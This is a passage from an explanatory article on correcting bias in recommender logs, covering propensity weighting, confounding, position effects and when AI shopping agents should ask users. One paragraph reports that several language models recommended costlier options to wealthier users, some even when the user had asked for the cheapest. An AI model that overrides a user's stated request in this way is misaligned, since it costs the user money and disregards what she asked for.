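The squared error is multiplied by 4 for a cell with a propensity of 0.2 and by 99 for a cell with a propensity of 0.01.

One remedy, called self-normalisation, is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cells. Suppose both users rate the film they love and only Ana rates the one she hates. The weights add up to 1.25 + 1.25 + 5 = 7.5, and the weighted errors add up to 20. Dividing 20 by 7.5 gives an estimate of 2.7, whereas dividing by the four cells gives 5. A self-normalised estimate cannot exceed the largest error in the log, but it has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

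The doubly robust version first guesses the error in every cell, including the empty ones, and then uses the recorded ratings to correct the guesses. If ê(u, i) is the guess, the estimate is

Σ [ê(u, i) + O(u, i) × (δ(u, i) − ê(u, i)) / P(u, i)] / (U × I).

Suppose the analyst guesses correctly that "always five" makes no error on loved films, but guesses an error of 3 instead of 4 on hated ones. The estimate is then 1.5, 2.75 or 4, depending on how many hated films the log includes. It still averages 2, but it varies only a quarter as much. As with choice sets, the estimate is unbiased if either the guesses or the propensities are right.

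Outside an experiment, the analyst has to estimate the propensities. Suppose people actually rate films they hate 20 percent of the time. If she estimates 40 percent, her plain weighted estimate for "always five" will average 1 instead of 2, and if she estimates 10 percent, it will average 4. Schnabel and colleagues point out that setting very small propensities a little too high may help, because this can reduce noise more than it increases bias.

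### Songs and coats

Schnabel and colleagues first tested the method on a table of film ratings that they had filled in themselves, so they knew every rating. They then hid 95 percent of the ratings, mostly low ones. One recommender mistook some one-star films for five-star films, and another mistook the same number of four-star films for five-star films. The true average error was 0.102 stars for the first and 0.026 for the second. The plain averages of the visible errors were 0.011 and 0.173, which wrongly made the first look more accurate. On average, the weighted estimates matched both true errors to three decimal places.

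For a test on real ratings, Schnabel and colleagues needed people who had rated things they didn't choose. Yahoo had collected over 300,000 ratings of songs that its users picked for themselves, and had also asked 5,400 users to rate ten songs drawn at random. The researchers also collected a smaller dataset by having 290 online workers look through a simulated shop for the coat they most wanted to buy, then rate 24 of the coats they had explored and 16 random ones. On each dataset, the researchers trained a standard recommender on the self-chosen ratings, with and without weights, and measured its squared error on the random ones.

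| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats | 1.202 | 1.093 |

The typical error in stars (the square root of these figures) fell from about 1.4 to 1.0 on songs and from 1.10 to 1.05 on coats. Both improvements were statistically significant, but only the one on songs is large.

The Yahoo propensities needed some of the random ratings. Schnabel and colleagues assumed that the chance of a rating depends only on how many stars the person would give, and calculated it by Bayes' rule:

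P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars).

The log supplies every term on the right except the last, the share of all songs that people would give r stars. Suppose users have rated 2 percent of all the songs they could have, and five-star ratings make up 20 percent of ratings in the log but 4 percent of ratings for random songs. The chance that someone rates a song she would give five stars is then 0.2 × 0.02 / 0.04 = 10 percent. To estimate the last term, Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5 percent of the random ratings, or about 2,700. The recommender without weights did not use these ratings, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

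For the coats, they estimated the propensities without random ratings, using the workers' age, sex, location and interest in fashion, along with each coat's type and colour and whether the shop promoted it. The gain was much smaller, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the propensities alone.

### The top five of ten songs

Squared error counts errors on all songs equally, but a site recommends only a few. Researchers therefore often report recall, the share of the items a person likes that a recommender puts near the top of its list. *Debias Can Be Unreliable* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual way of calculating recall from ratings of randomly chosen items can rank a worse recommender above a better one.

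In the Yahoo data, each test user rated ten random songs out of 1,000. The usual test has the recommender rank those ten and counts how many of the songs the user likes are in the top five. But a song in the top half of a random ten is typically in the top half of the catalogue, so the test measures roughly whether the recommender puts songs the user likes in its top 500, which is further than anyone scrolls.

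Wang, Shi and colleagues propose ranking the whole catalogue for each user and calculating the share of the user's liked test songs that appear in the top five. Few will, but the average over many users is an unbiased estimate of the true recall. They checked this on KuaiRec, a dataset of 1,411 users' reactions to almost all of 3,327 short videos, and then retested several methods.

| Method | KuaiRec, usual test | KuaiRec, true top five | Yahoo, usual test | Yahoo, new estimate |
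|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.6% | 2.57% | 70.9% | 1.31% |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 48.9% | 2.66% | 65.7% | 0.95% |
| Doubly robust | 48.5% | 2.62% | 72.0% | 0.75% |
| AutoDebias | 51.8% | 3.17% | 80.9% | 5.50% |
| DNS | 52.9% | 2.37% | 83.3% | 4.90% |

On KuaiRec, DNS, which learns partly by treating unrated items as rejected, ranked first in the usual test but last in true performance. Weighting raised the true figure only from 2.57 to 2.66 percent. On Yahoo, weighting and the doubly robust method both did worse than no correction. The doubly robust method scored 0.75 percent, not much better than the 0.5 percent that a random order would score.

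This doesn't contradict the fall in squared error on Yahoo, since an average over randomly chosen songs is a fair estimate of the average over all songs. But most people dislike most songs, so a recommender can greatly reduce its squared error by learning to predict low ratings for songs it would never have recommended, and still be no better at finding the five that someone would love.

### Causes missing from the log

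AutoDebias did much better than plain weighting on both datasets. It uses a small number of random ratings to tune its propensities and its guesses about missing ratings. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2023) explain this tuning in *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* and prove that it isn't always enough.

Suppose a friend tells someone about a film because it is exactly her kind of thing. The tip makes her more likely to watch and rate the film, and she is also more likely to enjoy it, but the site has no record of the tip. Even if the analyst works out the correct propensity for people with the same recorded characteristics, the bias of the weighted estimate is

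Cov( (O − P) / P, δ ),

the covariance between the error and the part of O that those characteristics don't predict. If the recommender's errors are smaller for films that people rated because of a friend's tip, the estimate will be too low. The doubly robust formula has the same problem, with δ − ê in place of δ.

Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, give an example in which weighting picks the wrong item and the standard checks don't detect it. A site can promote a popular item or a niche one. Everyone has a 70 percent chance of clicking on the popular item. Fans always click on the niche item, and other people never do. The site knows who the fans are and shows 90 percent of users the item that suits them better. The analyst has a log of items and clicks but doesn't know who the fans are.

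With 1,000 users, 400 of them fans, the log contains the following:

| Item | Shown to fans | Shown to others | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 360 | 60 | 360 | 86% |
| Popular | 40 | 540 | 406 | 70% |

If the site showed the niche item to everyone, only the 400 fans would click, compared with 700 people for the popular one. Suppose the analyst estimates the niche item's propensity as the share of users who saw it, 0.42. Weighting the 360 recorded clicks then gives 360 / 0.42 = 857, which reproduces the misleading click rate. Using the true propensity for fans, 0.9, gives the correct total of 360 / 0.9 = 400.

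A standard check is whether the weights for an item add up to the number of users. Here they do, since 420 / 0.42 = 1,000. Jeunen and London prove that propensities estimated by counting always pass this check in a large log, however strong the confounding. In the example, the analyst would get the right answer only if the site showed people their less suitable item more than about 22 percent of the time.

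A company can avoid this problem by storing the probabilities its own system used, but most public datasets leave them out, so outside researchers usually have the problem.

Li and colleagues propose using the random ratings more directly. They give each rating in the log an additional weight, keeping these weights as even as possible while making the weighted average error match the average error on the random ratings. This ties the estimate to data that no hidden cause has distorted. But a small random sample provides only an average to match, and many different sets of weights can match it.

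### Inferring hidden causes from what people watched

The deconfounder is designed to work without random ratings or recorded characteristics. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2020) apply it to recommendations in *Causal Inference for Recommender Systems*. They reason that a hidden cause affecting many films leaves a pattern in who has watched what. If people who see one Korean drama tend to see others, something links those films, perhaps a language or a local cinema, and an analyst may be able to adjust for it without knowing what it is.

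The method has three steps:

1. Fit a model of who watched what, ignoring the ratings. Each user gets a short list of numbers π(u) and each film a list λ(i), and the product π(u) · λ(i) predicts whether the user has watched the film.
2. Use this model to calculate â(u, i), how strongly one would expect user u to have watched film i. This stands in for the hidden causes.
3. Fit the ratings with the model θ(u) · β(i) × a + γ(u) × â(u, i) + ε, where a is 1 if she watched the film and 0 if not, θ(u) describes her tastes, β(i) describes the film, γ(u) is the effect of the stand-in and ε is random variation.

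Wang, Liang and colleagues imagine a woman who mostly watches westerns but has seen two Korean dramas and liked both. An ordinary recommender gives the dramas little weight because she has seen only two. Foreign films are hard to find where she lives, so their deconfounder treats the two good ratings as a stronger sign of taste and recommends more Korean dramas.

On the Yahoo and coat data, adding the method improved the recommenders' scores on all 12 comparisons for existing users, but mostly by very little. One measure of ranking quality, where a perfect score is 1, rose from 0.811 to 0.815 on songs and from 0.719 to 0.721 on coats. For new users, scores were worse with the method on 4 of 12 comparisons. These scores also come from ranking only the test items, so they have the same weakness as the usual recall test.

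### The dispute over the deconfounder

Yixin Wang and David Blei gave the method's justification in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018). They argued that a variable that explains all the correlations between exposures captures every hidden cause that affects more than one of them. The analyst must still record any cause that affects only one exposure, such as a friend's tip about a single film.

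Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, reply that a variable can explain how exposures relate to each other without explaining how they relate to the outcome. One of their examples can be adapted to two films. A quarter of users have watched neither film, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second and a quarter both. Only those who have watched exactly one would enjoy watching both. Whether someone watched the first film doesn't help predict whether she watched the second, so the deconfounder has no correlation to explain and makes no correction. But none of the users who watched both films enjoyed doing so, although half of all users would.

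D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, shows that even a perfect model of exposure is not enough to determine how many people would like a film. For example, 100 people might have identical viewing records. The exposure model implies that 50 of them are horror fans but can't identify which, and 50 of the 100 are logged as liking a certain film. Anywhere from none to all of the people who liked it could be fans. Suppose 30 percent of the whole population are fans. If everyone had that same viewing record, the share who would like the film could then be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent.

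More films would make it clearer who the fans are, but they create another problem. Once a viewing record is enough to tell for certain whether someone is a fan, no fan has the same record as a non-fan. The log then has no data on how fans would react to what only non-fans watch, so positivity fails. D'Amour proves that the effects can't be identified in either case without assumptions about the form of the relationship between hidden causes, exposures and outcomes, unless there was no confounding.

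Wang and Blei (2020) reply in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* by stating the assumptions more exactly. Some variable must explain the correlations between exposures and, together with the recorded characteristics, remove the confounding. The exposures must also determine this variable exactly, which is roughly true when there are many items and only a few hidden causes. Wang and Blei show that the examples of Ogburn and colleagues don't meet these conditions, and add that the method is "not a turnkey solution".

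In an update, Ogburn and colleagues accepted that the new assumptions are enough to remove the confounding, but objected that the original theorems still fail because they refer to the expected outcome for combinations of exposures and hidden causes that can't occur. Wang and Blei acknowledge that their theorems need further technical assumptions for this reason. The 2018 paper also points out that its theorems concern different quantities from D'Amour's. The recommender, for example, needs only the effect of watching one film on that film's rating, but it relies on one of the theorems that Ogburn and colleagues dispute.

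By the end, the two sides disagreed less about the mathematics than about how much to expect of the method. Both accept that the method depends on assumptions an analyst can't check from the log. For a film site, the assumption about single-film causes seems especially doubtful, since people often choose a film because of one review or one friend. D'Amour suggests that analysts could instead collect proxies, extra variables that the hidden cause affects but that don't themselves affect what people watch or how they rate it, or report the full range of answers that fit the data, as Barseghyan and colleagues did for car insurance.

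### Separating position from appeal

Most sites have far more clicks than ratings. Many companies correct clicks for position by estimating two numbers, one for the position and one for the item. If θ(k) is the effect of position k and γ(d) is the appeal of item d, then

P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ(k) + γ(d)))).

Engineers call this a two-tower model because they often use one neural network for each term. They train both on the log but rank items by γ alone.

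Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, explain when the two numbers can be told apart. Pick any number Δ(k) for each position, and define

θ′(k) = θ(k) + Δ(k) and γ′(d) = γ(d) − Δ(k).

The sum θ + γ hasn't changed, so the new numbers predict the same clicks. If every item always appears in the same position, the analyst can choose a different Δ for each position and so make any item seem as appealing as she likes.

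The invented travel site from earlier always listed the Harbour Hotel first and the Station Hotel tenth, and recorded 100 and 40 clicks per 1,000 visitors, respectively. The gap between them is 0.98 in the model's units. It could be due to position, appeal, or both, and the Station might even be the more appealing hotel.

If the Harbour sometimes appears tenth, its single γ means that γ(d) − γ′(d) must equal both Δ(1) and Δ(10), so the two are equal. The estimates can then change only by adding one constant to every position effect and subtracting it from every hotel's appeal, which doesn't change the ranking. When the site randomized the two hotels' positions, the Harbour's clicks fell from 100 in first place to 50 in tenth. That is a drop of about 0.75 on the model's scale, so position accounts for about three-quarters of the original gap and appeal for the rest.

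Items don't have to appear in every position, as long as those that appear in more than one link all the positions together. If one hotel has been both first and second, and another has been both second and third, the first and third positions are linked through the second.

Similar items can do the same job as swaps. If the model calculates appeal from features such as price and star rating, and two nearly identical hotels appear in first and tenth place, their appeal must be nearly the same, and most of the difference in clicks must come from position. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke show that the two offsets can differ by at most

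|Δ(1) − Δ(10)| ≤ 2L × (distance between the hotels' features),

where L is the most that estimated appeal can change per unit of distance. This involves a trade-off. If the analyst adds more features, fewer hotels will be close matches, and if she uses a very flexible model, L may be so large that the limit is of little use.

### When a good ranking makes learning harder

Other researchers had noticed that two-tower models performed worse when trained on clicks collected by better ranking systems. One suggested explanation was that a good system puts appealing items at the top, which confounds position with appeal.

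Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke found that this does no harm if the data identify the model and its formula is right. In that case, the correct parameter values fit the clicks in every position, however often the system puts each item there. If the formula is wrong, no parameter values fit everywhere, and the best fit depends on which combinations of item and position the ranking system has made common in the log.

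For example, suppose a site puts hotels with a sea view at the top, but the analyst's data have no field for the view. The hotels at the top get more clicks than their recorded features predict, and the model attributes the extra clicks to position. It then subtracts too much from every hotel at the top, so it underrates the hotels that guests prefer.

In simulations with a million user sessions, models with the right formula recovered the effect of position even from the best ranking system's data. A model with features did so even when the order never changed, while one with a separate number for each item needed some items to swap positions. The researchers then deliberately made the models wrong, for instance by giving the ranking system 136 features and the model only 100. These models' estimates of the position effect were wrong even when the order was fully random, and the error grew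 as the order became less random.

Part of the original puzzle came from how researchers ran their simulations. To imitate a good ranking system, they sorted results by experts' grades, which the features in the data can't fully predict. This amounted to leaving an important feature out of the model's input. When Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke replaced the grades with a ranking learned from the features, much of the effect disappeared.

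They also weighted each record by the inverse of the probability that the system put that item in that position. As long as the order varied at all, this removed the extra error caused by the ranking system, but not the error from the wrong formula. The simulated users all clicked as the two-tower model assumes, which real users may not do.

### Baidu's search results

In 2022, researchers released more than a billion search sessions from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and experts' grades for the results of about 7,000 searches. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) used part of this data to test whether correcting for position helps a model learn which pages are relevant.

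The corrected models predicted clicks better, but the corrections made little difference to how well the models ordered the results, which is the main test of a search engine. The scores below add up the experts' grades for the top ten results, with more weight for higher places. All the click-trained models in the table used the same description of each page.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 |
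| Model that predicts each click separately, no correction | 7.55 |
| Same, with a two-tower correction | 7.64 |
| Same, with inverse propensity weighting | 7.44 |
| Model that compares results with each other, no correction | 8.23 |
| Same, with a correction for position | 8.22 |
| BM25 | 9.54 |

Changing how the model learned from clicks raised the score far more than any correction did. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores pages by how well their words match the search, beat every model without using clicks. The corrections had bigger effects when the researchers trained large language models on the clicks from scratch, but they sometimes lowered the score. One model scored 7.25 without a correction, 7.46 with the two-tower correction, and 6.30 with weighting, which was worse than a random order.

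Position clearly affected clicks on Baidu, since four ways of measuring its effect gave similar answers. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues think this agreement also makes it unlikely that the data failed to separate position from appeal. They suggest other reasons for the poor scores. The models learned from the ten results that users saw, but the experts graded pages from as far down as the thousandth place, many of which were presumably much less relevant. Experts and users may also judge pages differently. Someone who searches for a football club may click on last night's score, while an expert gives the highest grade to the club's official site.

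If experts and users disagree, a correction can get a low score even if it found what users wanted. Better click prediction also doesn't prove that a correction worked. People click more on results at the top, so a model that is given each result's position will predict clicks better even if its estimates of appeal are no better than before.

### What a corrected click measures

The most dependable improvements came from some form of randomness. A few thousand ratings of randomly chosen items were enough to estimate the Yahoo propensities, and a few swaps in ranking can separate the effect of a hotel's position from its appeal. Random exposure means showing people things they probably won't like, but a site may need only a little of it. Corrections that relied on the ordinary log alone brought small or inconsistent gains on real data, and none of them reliably improved the top of the list.

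Even a perfect correction for clicks gives only the chance that a person would click on an item if the site showed it to her in a given place. Suppose a news site shows two articles at the top of the page to 1,000 readers each. The first has a sensational headline, and 300 people click, 200 of whom wish they hadn't. The second gets 150 clicks, and 140 of those readers are glad they read it. Both articles had the same exposure, so there is nothing to correct, and the first still has twice as many clicks.

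Some logs contain signs that may suggest a person regretted a click. Baidu's data include how long people stayed on a page and whether they went back to the results, though Hager, Deffayet and colleagues used only clicks and positions. These signs are ambiguous, because someone who leaves after five seconds may have found the page useless or got the phone number she needed.

A rating comes closer to a considered judgment because the person has usually tried the item. But the corrected ratings estimate how much she would enjoy a film if she watched it, not whether she wants to watch it. She might give five stars to a three-hour documentary about a famine and still not want to see it on a Friday night. The Netflix model can estimate what she would watch without a recommendation, but not whether she would be glad she watched it.

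## Past choices, stated wishes and AI agents that act on them

The simplest way to find out whether someone was glad she watched a film is to ask her. Her answer may also show where her viewing log is misleading, though what people say they want can be misleading too.

### Tweets people react to and tweets they want

In early 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting which ones a user would share, reply to or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared this ranking with what 806 American users said they wanted. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets from Twitter's ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

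Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, and they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than with a chronological list. An analyst who took that extra time as a sign of preference would have concluded that people wanted what the ranking gave them, including political tweets that were angrier and more hostile to the other side.

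Users rated the tweets in random order, so position on the page can't explain the low ratings. But their answers depended on which tweets they had to rate. When Milli and colleagues picked each user's ten favourites from the 20 or so, the selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Some users may really want to hear less from their opponents. Others might have welcomed polite tweets from them but may have seen few, because Twitter's ranking had picked about half of the tweets.

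### Interests people pick from a list

Many services ask for general interests instead, which is easier than asking about every item. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined six months of records from a mobile news app whose users pick the categories that interest them. For 77 percent of the 698 users with enough data, the category they clicked on most was one they had picked. The figure was still 62 percent when Park compared each user's clicks with someone else's list, so users' own picks account for only part of the match.

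The match was much worse beyond the top category. The overlap between users' stated interests and their three most-clicked categories averaged 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement. Someone who picks politics, sport and science but mostly clicks on politics, business and crime would score 0.2.

It isn't clear whether users' clicks or the interests they chose are closer to their preferences. Only 11 percent of the clicks that Park could check were on articles in that day's list of personal recommendations, compared with an expected 9 percent for lists drawn at random from the same articles. About 65 percent of all clicks came from headline sections. If editors fill those with politics, a reader who picked science will click on politics because it is there. The app also keeps only each user's latest list of interests, so some people may have changed theirs to match what they were already reading.

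### Knowing what you like

What people say about their tastes also depends on what they have had the chance to try, as the Google users who underestimated Bing showed. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who infers how much she likes each product from how much she enjoyed the combinations of products she has tried.

Suppose the coffee customer has drunk brand B only on Saturdays with guests, and rates those mornings 8 out of 10. The coffee may account for seven of those points and the company for one, or the other way round. If an agent asks whether she likes B, her answer will reflect both the coffee and the company, just as her log does. Drinking one cup of B by herself on a Tuesday would teach her more about the coffee than ten more Saturdays with guests. In the model, customers learn more slowly when a seller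 keeps offering familiar combinations, and faster when the seller breaks them up. The model doesn't show how often real customers confuse what they like about a product with what they like about the occasion.

### Surveys that assign the options

Economists have a more careful way of asking, called a discrete choice experiment. The researcher makes up the options, varies their features at random and asks people to choose. In *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025), for example, each respondent made 12 choices between three programmes to encourage walking. One programme always offered no incentive, and the other two varied in seven features, such as whether walkers earned money for themselves or for charity.

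Respondents are shown options at random, so their tastes can't affect which ones they see, and the confounding in the pet shop example can't arise. Respondents see every option side by side, and nothing is out of stock. The researcher can also include products that don't exist yet, or prices that no shop has charged. *Simulation in discrete choice models evaluation* (2024) points out that market data often vary too little to be useful. If a coffee has always cost £4, no log can show how many people would still buy it at £5.

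The drawback is that respondents don't have to live with their choices. Someone may say she would pay extra for fair-trade coffee and then buy the cheap one. Economists call this hypothetical bias. One remedy is to pick one question at random afterwards and make each respondent buy what she chose in it. Any answer might then cost her money, so she has a reason to answer truthfully. *Can immersive virtual reality be an alternative world for eliciting consumer willingness*, which used this method to study granola purchases, reports that people will pay less when the purchase may be real than when it is hypothetical.

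Researchers can also combine a survey with real purchases, an approach that *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) traces back at least to Manski in 1990. Suppose survey respondents say they would pay £1 extra for fair-trade coffee and £2 for same-day delivery, but in a trial with real prices they pay only 50p extra for fair trade. If they exaggerate everything by the same proportion, delivery is worth £1 to them. If they exaggerate mainly about things that make them look good, delivery is worth more than £1. Researchers can't tell from purchases which is right until somebody sells same-day delivery.

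### Thirteen pairs of lotteries

Ellis and Huang compared choices with written statements as ways of instructing an AI agent. Their 267 subjects, all U.S. adults, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries for them, and they could review their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they made their own choices from 13 new pairs. Each subject's bonus came from one of the new pairs, with the choice made by either the subject or an agent, so subjects had a financial reason to take every stage seriously.

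For each subject, one agent received only the 13 earlier choices and another received only the written instructions. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and had to predict the subject's 13 new choices.

| Basis for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy pairs | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
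| All 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The gap between 74 percent with the choices and 71 percent with the instructions is small but too consistent to be chance. An agent that knew nothing about the person achieved 65 percent, so the gap looks larger when measured as improvement, with nine points from the choices and six from the instructions. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder pairs of lotteries. In an easy pair, one lottery is plainly better, so nearly everyone picks it and the choice reveals little about the person.

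The instructions fell short mostly because people found them hard to write. When an AI turned the same 13 choices into written instructions, these did almost as well as the choices themselves, though they were about six times as long as the average subject's.

The agents were least accurate for people whose choices departed from standard theory. Suppose someone takes a certain $10 over an 80 percent chance of $15, but prefers a 20 percent chance of $15 to a 25 percent chance of $10. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so under the theory her preference should stay the same. For each pattern of this kind in a subject's choices, the agent given instructions was about four percentage points less accurate, and the agent given past choices was about two and a half points less accurate. Among people with no such patterns, the two agents were about equally accurate.

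The agent that relied on choices did better for 46 percent of subjects and the agent that relied on instructions did better for 28 percent, with a tie for the rest. Subjects also chose which agent should act for them. Among those without a tie, 56 percent picked the better agent, which is statistically no different from chance. A company therefore can't solve the problem by letting each customer decide what her agent should rely on.

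Ellis and Huang got similar results with GPT-5.4 and Claude, except when an agent had both the choices and the instructions and these pointed to different lotteries. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 percent, so an agent could buy different things for the same customer with the same records depending on which model it runs on.

The experimenters gave everyone the same 13 pairs of options, so nobody's options depended on her tastes, her income or an algorithm. Shopping logs rarely meet this condition. The experiment shows how much choices reveal about preferences when there is none of the confounding described in earlier sections. By contrast, if a bank offers risky funds only to wealthy customers, a poorer customer's record will look cautious however much risk she would have taken.

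Records of past choices can also be informative when they come from randomized tests. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used tests in which a news site showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. A small language model correctly predicted which of two headlines readers would click on 53.7 percent of the time, and 86.5 percent of the time after training on clicks from earlier tests. The untrained model tended to pick headlines phrased as questions, which got fewer clicks. The study compares click records with a model's guesses, so it doesn't show how well the readers could have described their own habits.

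### Agents with real shopping histories

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *APeB*, tested agents on 5,648 purchases from a video platform with a built-in shop. For each purchase, an agent received the buyer's vague first search, records of what she had watched, viewed and bought over the previous 60 days, and a list of about 14 products. It had to pick the one she bought.

GPT-5.2 picked correctly 95.9 percent of the time when the other products came at random from the whole dataset, but only 25.6 percent of the time when they were products the buyer had looked at before deciding. A random guess would be right about 7 percent of the time. With random alternatives, an agent can succeed just by ruling out products unrelated to the search, such as shampoo when the buyer searched for "campus" outfits. The second test is closer to what an agent has to do in practice, which is to work out why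 a particular buyer would choose one shirt over nine similar ones.

Without the history, GPT-5.2 was right 23.8 percent of the time, and adding 60 past records improved its score by less than two points. Replacing the buyer's first search with her last and most specific one improved it by nearly ten. In the lottery experiment, by contrast, choices were more informative than words. The results may differ because the buyer had already looked at the products by her last search and could have been describing the one she had settled on. A recommender trained on such records improved from 14.1 to 25.9 percent when it could use the histories, so they did contain useful information.

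Yang and colleagues warn that the purchases depend on what the platform ranked highly and had in stock. If a buyer's favourite shirt was out of stock in her size and she bought her second choice, an agent that picks the favourite counts as wrong.

Agents score much higher on tests with easier alternatives. In *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 people gave Claude agents their Amazon records. The agents ranked the items each person bought over the next three months together with 40 others from related categories, and at least one real purchase was in the top five 86.6 percent of the time. Adding people's Google and YouTube records raised this to 90.0 percent. But the 40 other items came from a public dataset, so the person may never have seen or rejected any of them.

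Histories may help so little partly because most of what they contain is irrelevant to the next purchase. In *MemRerank*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that pasting a raw purchase history into an agent's instructions was often ineffective, and that condensing it first into a short list of preferences produced better rankings. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), language models that read a person's whole browsing history identified the relevant preference only 62 to 67 percent of the time. Their main difficulty was deciding which clicks reflected taste. In *Beyond expert users*, agents that could query a simulated user's past purchases and ratings did no better than those that couldn't.

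Agents can also mistake what someone can afford for what she wants. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models identical requests from 32 invented users, along with each user's profile or emails. Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. With Claude Opus 4.8, the difference averaged $198 for a flight between Denver and Chicago. Some models did this even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. A user who asks for the cheapest flight has said what she wants on this occasion, even though wealthy people may well prefer business class on average.

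### An agent proposes brand A

This example uses invented numbers and the same customer as before, who ordered brand A 18 times and brand B twice. Her agent proposes to order A again, from a shop that has both. Let q be the chance that she would pick B if she saw both and thought about it.

Before looking at any orders, treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If she has picked B on b occasions and A on a, Bayes' rule gives

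P(q | orders) ∝ qᵇ × (1 − q)ᵃ,

and the average value of q is (b + 1) / (a + b + 2). With all 20 orders, this is 3/22, or 0.14, with a 90 percent interval from 0.04 to 0.27. On these figures A looks like a safe choice.

Both brands were in stock for only four of the orders, and she picked each brand twice. Those four orders alone give an average of 3/6, or 0.50, and an interval from about 0.19 to 0.81. The other 16 orders made the first estimate look precise but provided no information about q. The agent has no good reason to choose either brand over the other.

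If the shop had already ticked A on those four occasions, and half the time the customer clicks through without looking, her chance of ordering B is q/2. Two orders for B out of four are what one would expect from someone who picks B every time she looks. The average value of q rises to 0.69, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.97, so B is now the better guess. The correction depends on how often she clicks through without looking, which we can't work out from four orders.

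Suppose instead that B was always in stock, but the shop displayed it on only four of the 20 occasions, when its algorithm predicted she would be interested. She picked B twice and turned it down twice. Nobody knows what she would have done on the other 16 occasions, so she might have picked B anywhere from 2 to 18 times if she had always seen it. If the algorithm is any good, she was less keen on B on those 16 occasions and would have picked it at most about half the time, which lowers the upper limit to about 10. Her share for B is then between 10 and 50 percent, so the naive figure of 10 percent could be right. Weighting can't help, because B had no chance of appearing on the other 16 occasions.

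### When to act, look for better records or ask

Suppose that getting the wrong coffee costs the customer £1 in annoyance, and that answering a question costs her 20p worth of attention. If the agent orders A, the expected loss is q × £1, and if it orders B, the expected loss is (1 − q) × £1. The best guess therefore has an expected loss of

£1 × min(q, 1 − q).

If she always answers correctly, asking her removes this loss, so the agent should ask when the loss is more than 20p. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes a more general rule, in which the agent considers every answer it might get and asks only if the expected improvement exceeds the cost of the question.

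| What the record shows | Estimate of q | Expected loss from the best guess | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 orders, B always available | 0.14 | 14p | Order A |
| 4 orders with both in stock | 0.50 | 50p | Ask |
| Same, with A preselected and half the orders unexamined | 0.69 | 31p | Ask |
| B shown only when the shop predicted interest | 0.10 to 0.50 | 10p to 50p | Find out how the shop decides, or ask |

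An agent that counts all 20 orders will order A without asking because it estimates the expected loss at 14p. The estimate from the four useful orders alone is 50p.

Checking other records first can cost less than asking straight away. Suppose the agent has only the list of purchases, and on that evidence B is equally likely to have been in stock for all 20 orders or for only 4. The average value of q is then about 0.32, so ordering A straight away has an expected loss of 32p. Asking straight away costs 20p. If the agent can check the shop's stock record for 1p, half the time it will find that B was always available and order A, at an expected loss of 14p. The other half of the time it will find that B was usually missing and ask, at a cost of 20p. The average total is 1 + (14 + 20) / 2 = 18p, so the agent should check first. If the check cost more than about 3p, it should ask straight away.

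*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a check or a question is worthwhile only if it could change what the agent does. There is no point in asking which brand she prefers if every shop has sold out of B. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that someone with several agents has limited attention to divide among them. An agent that looks something up instead of asking her leaves her free to answer another agent.

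Whether the agent should ask depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If the wrong coffee cost her only 20p, the agent should never ask, because even at q = 0.5 the expected loss is 10p. For a non-refundable £500 flight, a 1 percent chance of a useless ticket is an expected loss of £5, which easily justifies a question. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) predicts that people decide whether to ask in the same way, with uncertainty mattering most when the stakes are high.

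*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) found that agents following such a rule satisfied users' preferences on household tasks 13 to 15 percent better than an agent trained to ask questions, while asking a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked less often the longer they reasoned, which is a problem when an agent's record of past choices is misleading.

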